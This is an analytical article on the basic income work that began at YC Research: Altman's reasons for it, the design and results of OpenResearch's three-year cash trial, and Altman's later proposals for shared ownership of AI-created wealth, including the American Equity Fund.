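# YC Research's basic income work as a response to AI-driven automation

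## Why did YC Research set out to test a basic income?

A basic income, also called a universal basic income (UBI), is regular cash paid to everyone, with no conditions and in amounts large enough to live on. A guaranteed income is also regular and unconditional, but it goes only to a chosen group, usually people on low incomes. YC Research was a nonprofit lab that Sam Altman founded in October 2015, when he was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches startups. In 2016 the lab set out to test a basic income in the United States, but it ended up testing a guaranteed income.

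Altman started the lab with $10 million of his own money. In *YC Research*, Altman (2015) explained that he wanted it to do work that startups are poorly suited to, such as research with very long horizons or technology that no single company should own. The lab soon supported both the Basic Income group and OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, along with HARC (a computing research community) and Cities (Altman, *YC Changes*).

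### Altman's argument

The project began with a blog post of 27 January 2016 that doubled as a job advertisement. Altman (2016), in *Basic Income*, offered to fund one researcher for five years and gave his reasons in a few paragraphs. A second post followed on 31 May, *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (2016), which Altman signed together with Elizabeth Rhodes, the researcher he had hired, and Matt Krisiloff, who was running the project. Put together, the two posts make this argument:

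1. Technology will go on eliminating traditional jobs.
2. The same technology will create great wealth and bring down the cost of living, so that a payment that looks unaffordable now will become affordable.
3. Some version of a basic income is therefore likely to arrive at national scale.
4. There is little data on how a basic income would work in the United States.
5. Researchers should therefore start testing it early.

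The claims about jobs, wealth and national policy are forecasts, and paying cash to a few thousand people cannot confirm or refute them. Altman was "fairly confident" of the outcome but gave no date and no estimate of how many jobs would be lost.

Plenty of people who favour more help for poor workers reject the forecast about jobs. Ludden (2024), in *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*, interviewed Chris Hughes, a Facebook co-founder who campaigns for guaranteed income, and Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute who opposes it. Neither worries much about mass job losses from AI, because new technology has created new kinds of work in the past. Strain's alternative also exposes a gap between the first premise and the third. Suppose a worker loses a $40,000 job to automation and can find only a $25,000 one. The government could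 pay the missing $15,000 on condition that the worker takes the new job. Displacement on that scale calls for a wage subsidy at least as much as for a basic income, and Altman's conclusion follows only if there are too few jobs left to subsidise. (Strain is on the panel of outside experts that OpenResearch's *About us* page lists as guiding the lab's research, so the project did not lack for sceptics.)

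The premise about abundance matters most, since it is Altman's whole answer to how a basic income would be funded. The May post concedes that a basic income "seems fiscally challenging today" and relies on future technology to change that. But a richer country does not automatically collect more tax revenue. Altman himself expected the new wealth to go mostly to the richest people. In Business Insider's *The inside story of one man's mission*, he predicted that inequality would get "a lot, lot worse" under a basic income and that the world should prepare for trillionaires. He wanted a minimum income but no maximum. The government would then have to tax large fortunes to fund that minimum, and in May 2016 Altman and his co-authors wrote that they did not yet know how to pay for it. He returned to that problem in 2021, and by 2026 he preferred shared ownership to fixed cash payments.

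The claim that little data existed is about half right. The federal government ran four randomised experiments between 1968 and 1980 on a negative income tax, a payment to poor households that shrinks as their earnings rise. The trial's planning document, *Design for “The causal effects of basic income”* by Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, reports that annual hours of work in those experiments fell by 5 to 7.9 percent for men, 7 to 13.2 percent for single women with children, and 17 to 21.1 percent for married women with children. Alaska has also long paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, but the 2019 payment of $1,606 was too small to live on.

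Much of the existing data was poor. Rhodes and colleagues point out that the old experiments suffered from non-random selection, different dropout rates across groups, and families misreporting their income. Those are good reasons for a new trial, but Altman gave a different one. He told BuzzFeed News (2016) that the earlier studies were "not super relevant to the world in 2016" because technology now let people accomplish so much more with so much less. That reasoning weakens the case for his own experiment. If forty years of technical change make a 1970s experiment irrelevant to 2016, then an experiment from around 2020 may not be very relevant to a later economy in which machines do most of the work, which is the economy he wanted to prepare for.

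The case for a basic income rested on value judgements as well as forecasts. Altman wrote that in fifty years it would seem ridiculous "that we used fear of not being able to eat" to motivate people, which is a moral claim phrased as a prediction. He also held that equality of opportunity is impossible without some version of a guaranteed income (a term he used interchangeably with "basic income"), and the May post begins its reasoning with the belief that everyone should have enough to meet basic needs. A trial can inform these views in limited ways, for instance by showing whether poor people take more risks when they have a financial cushion, but it cannot settle whether hunger is an acceptable way to motivate people to work.

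### What he wanted to find out

A trial can show how people behave and feel when they receive the money, and most of the questions in Altman's January post are about that. He asked whether recipients would spend their days playing video games or make new things, and whether they would be happy and fulfilled. He also asked whether people freed from the fear of going hungry would accomplish more and benefit society more, and whether recipients as a whole would create more economic value than they received.

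Altman accepted that some people might play video games, the possibility raised in the first question. When BuzzFeed News asked whether more play would be so bad, he said it would be fine, that hard work has no value for its own sake, and that the world was heading towards a point where not everyone needs to work. He cared about the overall result. "Some people will do nothing", he said in the same interview, but others would create "incredible new wealth", as he had seen founders do who could not have started a company without Y Combinator's support. That April he said on the *Freakonomics* podcast, as quoted in Slashdot's *VC, Entrepreneur Says Basic Income Would Work*, that perhaps 90 percent of people would smoke pot and play video games, but if the other 10 percent created new products and wealth, the result would still be "a huge net-win".

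A little arithmetic shows what that remark demands. At $1,000 a month, ten recipients cost $120,000 a year. If one of the ten is productive, that person has to add $120,000 a year, over and above what he or she would have produced anyway, before the group creates as much value as it receives. Even that understates the bar. The payment itself only moves money from one pocket to another; the real loss is the work that the other nine stop doing. Nine full-time jobs at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour pay about $135,000 a year, and most jobs pay more. A few very successful founders could clear the bar easily. But returns of that sort come from rare people, and a sample of 1,000 recipients might not contain a single one. Altman's wager could be correct and a trial of this size could still miss it. (Nor did anything like the 90 percent appear: recipients in the eventual trial worked on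 average 1.3 hours a week less.)

Rhodes saw another obstacle within weeks of taking the job. She told Knibbs (2016), in *Can a Bay Area Startup Incubator Reinvent Income?*, that productivity was too subjective to be an outcome in its own right. The researchers would instead ask how people spent their time, including working, volunteering and looking after children. The slides in *Basic Income Project* (Rhodes, 2017) show that by June 2017 the plan had grown to dozens of outcomes, from self-employment and debt to sleep, stress hormones and voter turnout. The plan kept Altman's questions about idleness and happiness, but none of its outcomes measures the total value that recipients create, which his net-win argument depends on.

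From the start, he ruled out studying how a basic income would affect the overall cost of living, which he called important but beyond the project's scope. A small trial couldn't show this effect. Landlords may raise rents and take part of the money if every tenant in a city has an extra $1,000 a month, but they won't notice if only one tenant in several thousand has it. Rhodes told Knibbs the same about jobs and the wider economy, since seeing those effects would require paying everyone in a city. This is still a large omission, because a payment counts as a basic income only if people can live on it, and that depends on prices.

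### Two motives

Altman and the people he hired had slightly different reasons for pursuing the project. In Motherboard's *100 People in Oakland Will Get Free Money*, Krisiloff said that many jobs were getting worse in pay and security, and that the trend would probably become a problem if it continued. He said Y Combinator works with companies whose tools let people do more with less, so automation was on the team's mind and "it drives the interest". MIT Technology Review, reporting on Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for basic income in 2016, also found that the main motive appeared to be worry about automation and AI displacing workers.

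Rhodes came from research on poverty. She had just finished a joint doctorate in social work and political science, with fieldwork on health and education in the slums of Nairobi, when the lab chose her from more than 1,000 applicants. In an interview with Onello in *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?*, she recalled that Altman had originally wanted ways to soften job losses from AI, while she had studied the existing safety net and how to support low-income families better, and had written a paper revisiting the negative income tax.

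The two motives overlapped. Altman's January post mentions ending poverty as well as automation, and in 2016 Rhodes described Oakland as a microcosm of what might be coming, a place where technology puts people out of work while its makers grow rich. The written plans are closer to Rhodes's motive, though. Her June 2017 slides give four reasons for the experiment: changes in the labour market, rising deep poverty, a safety net that cannot meet "both current and forthcoming needs", and the need to explore alternatives. The first reason and the word "forthcoming" may refer to automation, but the list doesn't mention it explicitly.

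The September 2017 proposal moved further from Altman's starting point. The Basic Income Earth Network, an international association that follows the subject, reported that the researchers wanted a "holistic approach" to effects on individuals, including health, well-being and attitudes to risk, whereas earlier experiments had concentrated on work. The *Basic Income Study* page of the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, which was to carry out the fieldwork, describes the project as exploring "an alternative to the traditional social safety net". In the final design, Rhodes and colleagues justified the trial by citing inequality, stagnant wages and benefit rules that penalise people for finding work, and their introduction does not mention automation.

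This made the study worth doing even if AI never eliminated any jobs. It also meant that the researchers chose participants by age and income and did not seek out people who had lost work to automation.

### From a blog post to a trial of 3,000 people

Altman's first plan was loose, and he acknowledged that he and his colleagues were "far from experts on this kind of research". He imagined paying a group of Americans for five years, and he was especially interested in combining people picked at random with people "who are driven and talented but come from poor backgrounds". The second group makes sense for someone who funds startups and expects a minority to create most of the wealth. Including it would have made it harder to estimate what cash does for ordinary recipients, and the later designs dropped it in favour of random selection.

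The May post announced a pilot in Oakland, California, a city with both concentrated wealth and considerable inequality, and close to where the team lived. Motherboard reported a tentative plan to give about 100 residents $1,000 to $2,000 a month for six months to a year, whether or not they had jobs. The pilot was meant to work out how to pay people, draw a sample and collect data. Rhodes said it could not answer any research questions, since nobody quits a job over six months of payments. The full study would not use the pilot's data.

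The pilot began in September 2016. Fewer than ten people took part, according to a later report by the Basic Income Earth Network, because the researchers struggled to make sure that participants would keep their means-tested benefits. These benefits shrink as a household's income rises, so a family that receives $1,000 in cash can lose part of its other support. This would hurt the family and spoil the measurement, since the true gain would be less than $1,000 by an amount that varied between participants.

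Planning for the main study went ahead regardless. In February, *Hiring for Basic Income* (Krisiloff, 2017) reported that the team was close to a final design, and in September, *Basic Income Research Proposal* (Rhodes, 2017) presented a draft for comment. The study would enroll 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in two states, all with incomes below the median for their area. A random 1,000 would receive $1,000 a month for three to five years. The other 2,000, the control group, would receive $50 a month and answer the same surveys.

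The researchers acknowledged that this was not strictly a test of a universal basic income, and the Basic Income Earth Network set out their reasons. They excluded people on higher incomes because an extra $1,000 changes little for them and because most plans would recover the money from them in tax. They also decided against paying everyone in one place, as an experiment in Dauphin, Canada, had done in the 1970s, because they could not afford to include enough towns for a reliable result. Both choices are sound for a study of poor households, but together they made the project a trial of a guaranteed income. Rhodes and colleagues use that term in the abstract of the final design, although they kept "basic income" in the title.

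Rhodes had hoped to start in early 2018, but the start slipped to 2019. In August 2018, *Y Combinator Hits Bumps along the Way to Testing Universal Basic Income* (Watterson, 2018) listed what was holding the study up. The lab would not begin until it had raised all the money. It also needed approval from the ethics boards at Stanford and the University of Michigan, and it had to be sure that recipients would not run into trouble with the tax authorities or lose state and federal benefits.

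In-person enrolment began in autumn 2019 in Texas and Illinois. About half the participants had joined when the COVID-19 pandemic arrived in March 2020, and the team enrolled the rest by telephone. During enrolment, the lab changed its name to OpenResearch. According to a note dated 5 June 2020 at the top of Altman's founding post, it no longer had any affiliation with Y Combinator, though Altman has a seat on its board. In October 2020, more than four and a half years after the job advertisement, Rhodes and her team drew the 1,000 people who would receive $1,000 a month. By then the plan was to pay all of them for three years. Many participants had already lost jobs in restaurants and other services because of the pandemic.

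## What does the cash study show about a future in which AI replaces jobs?

The cash study shows how low-income Americans respond to an extra $1,000 a month when they can also find paid work. Altman wanted to prepare for an economy in which many people could not find work. The study's evidence is unusually good, but only some of it applies to that kind of economy.

### How the trial worked

The 3,000 participants, all aged 21 to 40, lived in ten counties in north central Texas, including the Dallas area, and nine in northern Illinois, including the Chicago area. In 2019 their household incomes were at most three times the federal poverty level. The average was about $29,900, so $1,000 a month raised it by about 40 percent. Two nonprofits made the payments from November 2020 to October 2023.

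Because the draw in October 2020 was random, the two groups were alike at the start, and the researchers could attribute later differences to getting $1,000 a month instead of $50. They interviewed participants after about 18 and 30 months, with response rates of 97 and 96 percent. They also sent participants monthly online surveys, gave them a phone app for recording how they spent the day, and obtained wage records from state unemployment insurance agencies for most of those who agreed to share them. Pathways to Work, a federal clearinghouse that grades research on employment programmes, gives the study its top rating.

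### What happened to work

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, last revised January 2026) reports the study's results on work. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Recipients were also 4.1 percentage points less likely to be employed, and they worked one to two fewer hours a week. Their partners reduced their hours by about as much.

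Most of the drop in work came from people leaving their main job rather than dropping a second one. Recipients also spent 0.8 months longer out of work between jobs, on top of an average of 7.8 months. They did not end up in better jobs. The researchers asked about pay, benefits, stability and daily life at work, and could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Economists who forecast the results had been more optimistic about wages.

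The gap in employment widened as the trial went on. Pathways to Work reports that in the state records it was 3.7 points in the sixth quarter and 7.0 points in the eleventh. The gap shrank after the payments stopped and was no longer statistically significant.

OpenResearch's *Key Findings* still gives smaller estimates, a fall of $1,500 in earnings and 2 percentage points in employment, in line with the first version of the paper that Vivalt and colleagues released in July 2024. A version listed by May 2025 has $2,000 and 3.9 points, and the September 2025 revision has $1,800 and the same 3.9 points. The use of state records seems to explain most of the change in the employment figure. Survey answers alone still show a fall of only 2.3 points, the records alone show 6.6, and the current estimate of 4.1 combines the two. The records miss some gig and contract work, but the researchers found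 no sign that recipients had moved into it.

Luke Shaefer, who co-directs a cash programme in Flint, Michigan, told The 19th (2024) that it was hard to see the employment effects "as anything but modest", but he was judging an earlier, smaller figure. Vivalt and colleagues now call the effect moderate, which seems fair for a 5 to 6 percent drop in income and hours. Very few people stopped working because of the money.

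The two groups' payments differed by $950 a month, or $11,400 a year, so the $1,800 reduction in recipients' own income works out to about 16 cents for each extra dollar they received. For the whole household, the researchers' preferred estimate is a fall of about $3,200 a year, or 28 cents per dollar. Participants reported a larger fall, $4,300, but the researchers scaled it down because people give less accurate answers when asked for a single total. Some of the household effect may be an investment, since *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found that other household members earned less but were more likely to be in education or training.

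A government running the same programme would lose much less than 28 cents per dollar. The marginal value of public funds divides what a policy is worth to its recipients by its net cost to the government. A $1 payment is worth $1 to the recipient, who can spend it on goods or use it to work less. It costs the government that dollar plus the tax it would have collected on the lost earnings. Vivalt and colleagues estimate the lost tax at only about 4 cents, because low earners pay little tax on each extra dollar. The ratio is then 1 divided by 1.04, or about 0.96.

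A ratio near one means that the money reaches people with little waste, not that the programme pays for itself. The ratio leaves out any harm done by the taxes that fund the programme, as well as possible long-term gains for recipients' children, which could raise the ratio.

### Answers to Altman's questions

Altman asked in 2016 whether recipients would play video games or make new things. They did slightly more of the first, and leisure took up the largest part of the time they gained. One man who had been working 72 hours a week told OpenResearch that he had taken a break and was mostly "playing a game". Recipients also became more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but the payments had close to zero effect on whether they started one. The trial could have missed a small increase, since the data are compatible with a rise of up to 2.5 points and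 the estimate grew over time. The new businesses were not very large. For example, one recipient bought a vending machine for an apartment block.

The results were disappointing on his question about happiness. Recipients were more satisfied with their lives in the first year, but the difference shrank in the second and was gone by the end of the study. Mental health followed the same pattern, and the researchers ruled out even small improvements in physical health.

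He also wondered whether people would accomplish more if they no longer feared going hungry. The trial is a weak test of this, because recipients' access to food improved at first but then fell back to the control group's level. Recipients reported spending $284 a month more than the control group, with the largest share going to everyday goods and services, and finished with roughly the same net worth. They did not earn significantly more degrees.

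The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that supports stronger income support, sees more promise in the results for younger people. The center's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* reports that participants in their 20s worked slightly under two hours less per week and spent most of that time on education. This is plausible, but Vivalt and colleagues treat the age results as exploratory. They ran many comparisons, and the gains in education among younger recipients were generally too small to distinguish from chance.

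Altman's last question was whether recipients as a whole would create more economic value than they received. Measured by earnings over three years, they did not, because their households earned less. Unpaid work could have made up the difference, but the time diaries show no clear increase in housework and rule out even a small increase in childcare. Any large benefits from the payments have yet to appear or fall on people the researchers have not followed for long enough, such as the recipients' children.

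### Why other pilots seem to disagree

Many American cities have run similar programmes. Some advocates argue that cash makes people work more. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a review for the American Enterprise Institute, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which together paid about $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 both assigned the money at random and published results on employment.

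Across those 30 pilots, employment rose by 0.8 points on average, but it fell by 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients. Half of the pilots had 151 recipients or fewer, and small samples produce extreme results by chance, which helps explain why the estimates range from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20. A simple average counts a pilot with 100 recipients as much as one with 3,202. Weighting the results by the number of recipients turns the rise of 0.8 points into a fall of about 0.4.

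The largest pilot, in Los Angeles, lost 55 percent of its original sample before it ended, so its size does not guarantee a reliable result. The cash study lost very few people, and its researchers could check participants' answers against state records. Its estimate therefore deserves more trust than any average of the 30 pilots.

Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income and funded some of the early pilots, takes the opposite view in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026). The memo draws on more than 40 programmes, some without a control group, and concludes that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". Some of its most striking numbers compare the same people before and after, such as the rise in employment among Seattle participants from 37 to 66 percent during the pilot.

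The cash study shows why before-and-after comparisons can mislead. OpenResearch reports that employment among recipients rose from 58 percent at enrolment to 72 percent by the end. Employment in the control group, which received $50 a month, also rose, from 59 to 74 percent, because the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Without a control group, the payments would have seemed to cause the recipients' 14-percentage-point rise.

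The reviewers also counted different things. For a pilot in Ithaca, New York, Economic Security Project reports that full-time work among recipients rose by 10 percentage points over the year. Corinth and Mayhew, who count any paid job and subtract the change in the control group, list an effect of zero for the same pilot. Both figures can be correct, but only the second is an estimate of the money's effect on employment.

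Economic Security Project highlights the cash study's single parents, who were 18 percent less likely to work two jobs and spent more time with their children, but does not mention the average fall in employment among all recipients. The American Enterprise Institute also has critics of guaranteed income on its side, including Michael Strain, but in this case its reviewers used the stricter method and were open about its limits.

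### Adding to a wage and replacing one

People still cite the cash study in debates about AI. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), a piece for the Basic Income Earth Network dated 30 November 2026, mentions OpenResearch's findings. Using them this way is a problem because the trial measured an income effect, which is the change in how much people work when they have more money but their wage stays the same, while workers displaced by AI lose their wage.

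A woman who works full time at $15 an hour earns $31,200 a year. An extra $12,000 raises her income by 38 percent to $43,200, and she can decide how much of the gain to take as free time. If she responds like the average recipient, she gives up about $1,900 in wages and still has more than $41,000. If software takes over her job and she cannot find another, the same $12,000 leaves her with 62 percent less than she used to earn. She then has plenty of free time that she did not choose, and she would need $2,600 a month to replace her wages.

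Many workers might instead keep their jobs at lower pay. A cut from $15 to $10 an hour would give a worker a reason to work more, because she would be poorer, but also a reason to work less, because each hour would pay less. The trial didn't change wages, so it can't show which effect would be stronger.

Wages for low-income workers were rising quickly at the time. OpenResearch reports that recipients' average household income, excluding the payments, rose from about $30,000 at enrolment to $45,710 in the third year, while the control group's reached $50,970. When the researchers write that the cash lowered incomes, they mean that recipients' incomes rose less than the control group's.

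The trial was less like Altman's scenario than the pandemic makes it seem. About four in ten participants had no job at enrolment, but many of the lost jobs came back, and federal aid helped in the meantime. Corinth and Mayhew describe how unemployed people could receive an extra $300 a week from December 2020 to September 2021, though some states stopped sooner. That comes to about $1,300 a month, more than the study paid. Most of the main results come from 2022 and 2023, after the worst disruption had passed, so they are a better guide to normal times than to mass unemployment.

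The cash may reduce work more where jobs are easier to find. Recipients in Texas cut back on work more than those in Illinois, and employment was growing much faster in the Texas counties. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to leave a job when they expect to find another soon. If so, people might be less willing to quit in an economy that is losing jobs. The evidence is tentative, because the researchers had not planned this comparison and the states differ in other ways, such as living costs and public benefits.

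### Limits of a small, temporary experiment

A basic income would also last much longer than three years. Someone who knows the money will stop has good reason to keep a job that would be hard to get back, so the trial may understate how much less people would work if they were paid for life. But she also has reason to take time off or study while the money lasts, which would have the opposite effect. The end date did seem to affect behaviour, as recipients took more steps to find work in the final year.

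Recipients used nearly all of the money as it arrived, either to buy things or to work less. In this respect, they treated it as if it were permanent. A standard economic model predicts that a 30-year-old would instead save about 90 percent of the payments and spend only about $95 a month more. The trial is therefore somewhat more informative about a lasting income than the model would suggest.

The trial did not test the effects of higher taxes, because private donors and a federal research grant funded it. Taxes for a national programme would leave some people with less money and, depending on the tax, could also give them less reason to earn. Automation would make the programme harder to fund, since governments raise much of their revenue from wages. The estimate of 4 cents in lost tax covers people who work slightly less, and the loss would be far larger if their wages disappeared.

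The study's 1,000 recipients, spread over 19 counties, were too few to affect rents, prices or pay. If a basic income let millions of people turn down bad jobs, employers might have to offer more, or they might automate those jobs sooner. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that in models of how workers and employers find each other, a basic income can either raise or lower employment, and can leave either workers or employers better off.

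Corinth and Mayhew add that a permanent payment to everyone could change attitudes to work. Recipients in the cash study, if anything, came to value work more, and they viewed people without jobs more negatively. But their neighbours still had to earn a living and did not receive the $1,000 a month.

### If human work is worth little

Automation would also change what counts as a good result. Today, when people work less, fewer goods and services get made. If machines could do the same work better and more cheaply, society would lose almost nothing when someone took an hour off. The trial's main negative finding, that people with more money work less, would then no longer be a drawback.

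This is a strong reply to anyone who cites the fall in work as proof that a basic income would fail in an automated economy. However, the trial did not find the benefits that supporters would most want in such an economy. Recipients who chose to work slightly less were no happier after the first year. The trial has no evidence on whether people would be content after losing a full-time job, along with its colleagues and routine. Vivalt and colleagues argue that recipients' choices show how much they value time away from work, but that value could fall quickly once people have nothing but free time.

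Some findings depend less on the job market. Recipients spent the money on a wide range of needs and gave more to friends and family. They built up little wealth, so people who rely on such a payment would probably need it for as long as they are out of work. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or improving themselves, which suggests that cash alone would not lead many people in an automated society to take up caring or study. The study also showed practical obstacles to paying people. The organisers had to open bank accounts for 348 people who had none, and Illinois had to pass a law so that recipients would not lose food and childcare benefits.

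A trial closer to Altman's concern would enrol people whose jobs had recently been automated and follow those who could not find new ones. Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* makes a related case for giving people cash at turning points in their lives, including the loss of a job. The cash study did not single out such people, so it cannot show whether $1,000 a month does more for a displaced worker than for anyone else.

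## What did Altman propose in "Moore's Law for Everything" and afterwards?

The cash study could test what people do with $1,000 a month, but not how to pay for a national programme. Altman and his co-authors had left that question open in 2016. On 16 March 2021, four months after the study's payments began, Altman (2021), who was by then running OpenAI, published an answer in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. The essay does not mention the study, which had no results yet. It discusses where the money should come from and who should own the assets that produce it.

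### From cheap labour to shared ownership

Moore's law is the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman thought AI could lower the price of housing, food, education and most other things in a similar way, because wages make up so much of what they cost. His example is a house that robots build with solar power on land you already own, using materials they mine on the site. The house would cost little more than renting the robots, which would be cheap because other robots made them.

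Altman expected the price of many kinds of labour to fall towards zero and power to shift from workers to the owners of companies, land and other assets. He wrote that people would still have jobs, but that many of those jobs would create little economic value in today's sense. He expected most people to end up worse off if policy did not adapt.

He also gave dates, which he had not done in 2016. He predicted that software would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, which it did. He expected it to do assembly-line work within ten years and later almost everything, including scientific research.

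Altman wanted governments to tax companies and land rather than income, and to give citizens some of the ownership as well as money. He thought that taxing higher incomes at higher rates, the usual way to reduce inequality, had worked badly and would work "much, much worse in the future". An income tax raises much of its money from wages, so its base shrinks when wages fall.

### The American Equity Fund

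Altman called his plan the American Equity Fund and offered it as a conversation starter. Companies above a valuation he did not specify would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. Private landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value each year in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution of shares and dollars from the fund.

A company worth $100 billion, with a billion shares, would issue 25 million new shares and hand them over, spending no cash. Its existing shareholders would bear the cost, because each of their shares would represent a slightly smaller part of the company. They would own about 78 percent of it after ten years and about half after 28. Altman therefore wanted the tax to stay well below companies' average growth rate, so that owners would still get richer while their portion shrank.

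Altman preferred a tax in shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. He also thought that people who own part of a company want it to do well. His proposal for land drew on Henry George, a nineteenth-century American economist who argued that land gains value mostly from what other people build and do around it.

Altman's estimate of the payment after ten years works out as follows.

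| | Companies | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion |
| After doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion |
| After a 15 percent drop caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5 percent | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion |
| Per adult, for 250 million adults | $8,500 in shares | $5,100 in cash |

The total is $13,600 a year, which Altman gives as about $13,500. The cash study paid less, $12,000 a year, but paid it all in cash. The fund would pay $425 a month in cash, well below the rent on a typical American apartment.

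The payment depends most on the assumption that values double; if they didn't, it would be $6,800. The drop in asset values caused by the tax matters less. If it were 30 percent instead of 15, each adult would still get $11,200. The company figure is also too high, because it covers all American companies while the tax would exempt the smaller ones. Altman also doesn't adjust for inflation. At 2 percent a year, $13,600 in 2031 would be worth about $11,200 in 2021 dollars. He expected AI to push prices down instead.

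The timetable doesn't fit the estimate either. To soften the transition, Altman would apply the full 2.5 percent rate only after GDP had grown by 50 percent from the time the law passed. He notes that GDP's last 50 percent increase took 13 years. At that pace, nobody would be receiving $13,500 after ten years, because the full rate would not yet apply. GDP would have to grow by about 4.1 percent a year to get there in time, yet Altman presents $13,500 as the payment even if AI does not speed up growth.

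Land causes a different problem, because a rise in its price would probably increase rents as well as the dividend. Altman assumes the price will double, partly because land is one of the few things AI cannot make more of. But land usually gets more expensive because people will pay more to use it, and that includes tenants. Robots may make houses cheap to build, but the land under them would still be expensive. Altman himself warns that redistribution will not work if housing costs keep soaring.

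### What could go wrong, and what a tax economist thought

Altman acknowledges several difficulties. Companies might move abroad to escape the tax, so he suggests basing it on the share of their revenue that comes from America. They might also stay private, so he would let the tax build up for a few years on private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, and collect it in cash if they never go public. Land is hard to value separately from the buildings on it, so he proposes either federal assessors or local ones, with a general reassessment wherever too many sale prices differ widely from the official estimates. He also wants a constitutional amendment to limit the tax, in case voters keep awarding themselves more.

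Altman offers no remedy for what he calls a larger problem, the incentive for companies to pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it. The fund would take 2.5 percent of a company's market value every year, and a company can reduce that value by paying out money it would otherwise keep. The tax could therefore discourage some of the growth it is meant to share.

William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, discussed the plan with Altman at a seminar that the AI research organisation GovAI published as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Gale agreed that the income tax falls increasingly on labour and is a poor tool for this job. "I love the idea of making everybody an owner", he said. But he worried about administration, because if the government taxed only companies and land, rich people would move their money into bank accounts,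 gold, art and yachts.

Altman replied that he had left those things out deliberately, because someone would have to value each painting, whereas a listed company has a public share price. He also argued that leaving out yachts does little harm, since a yacht does not grow in value or make its owner steadily richer. This argument is reasonable for yachts but less convincing for gold and art, which can rise in price for decades. Gale thought the international side was solvable, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on the income they earn in the country.

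Gale was more cautious about the technology than Altman. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago, and Gale expected health care and education, which also depend on human contact, to get cheaper more slowly than computing. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As wages rise across the economy, services that cannot raise their productivity become relatively expensive. If Gale is right, the fund's dollars would buy less of what poor families need than Altman hoped. Gale favoured a basic income on top of existing benefits, combined with a wage subsidy. He said he did not know what to do if labour income went to zero.

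An audience member asked why anyone should hand out shares when the government could tax capital and hand out cash. Gale thought the choice would make little difference at first, but that more people might build up some wealth over ten or twenty years because they are more likely to save shares than cash. Altman answered that someone given $3,000 may resent Jeff Bezos when Amazon's shares rise, but someone given a share of Amazon will be pleased.

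The cash study gives Gale's point some indirect support, since its recipients ended with about the same net worth as the control group. But nobody in the study received shares. Altman would stop people selling or borrowing against their *future* distributions, but they could do what they wanted with shares they had already received. A family short of rent would sell its shares, probably to someone richer. If most poor families did that every year, the fund would in effect be paying them cash, and ownership would gradually become as concentrated as it was before.

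At the seminar Altman said people should take his forecasts about technology seriously, but that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

### Compute and a share of what AI creates

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman wondered whether people might someday need "universal basic compute" more than a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of compute, the processing capacity that runs AI systems, and could use it, sell it or give it away, for instance to cancer researchers. He gave no quantity, price or funding plan.

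By July 2025 Altman openly doubted cash payments. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* describes two futures he set out in an interview. In one, powerful AI is freely available, and people earn more by using it without owning any of it. In the other, a few companies own the systems that create most of the value, and society demands a new economic model. He did not think simply receiving monthly cheques "would be good for people". He wanted "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", so that people would feel they were taking part in something that grows.

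OpenAI then took up the idea of ownership in a set of policy proposals released on 6 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that they included a public wealth fund, a publicly managed investment fund whose returns go to citizens. OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and the fund proposal is much less specific than Altman's 2021 essay. OpenAI did not give the fund a size, a funding formula or rules for running it, according to progress.org's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a machine-written wiki entry on the document.

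On 30 April he made the change of view explicit, telling Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had. He still thought a fixed cash payment could be useful, and The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* notes that he has not rejected the idea entirely.

### A public stake in AI companies

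On 2 June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, which they would pay in shares. Fortune (2026) reports that the shares would go into a public fund giving Americans dividends, voting rights and seats on company boards. Cappelletti and Kim's *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting about the public ownership* (2026) reports that Altman asked for a meeting and told Sanders that he too wanted the public to hold equity in AI companies, but could not support 50 percent. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), Altman had already been pressing the general idea on the Trump administration for about a year, and President Trump said that it "would make 'em rich", meaning the public.

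Altman proposed that every leading American AI developer give 5 percent of its equity to a fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund. In July, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* put OpenAI's contribution at about $42.6 billion, based on its $852 billion valuation in March. The plan would also need Anthropic, Google and Meta to take part, and Quartz (2026) found it unclear whether they would agree. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the talks were very preliminary and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

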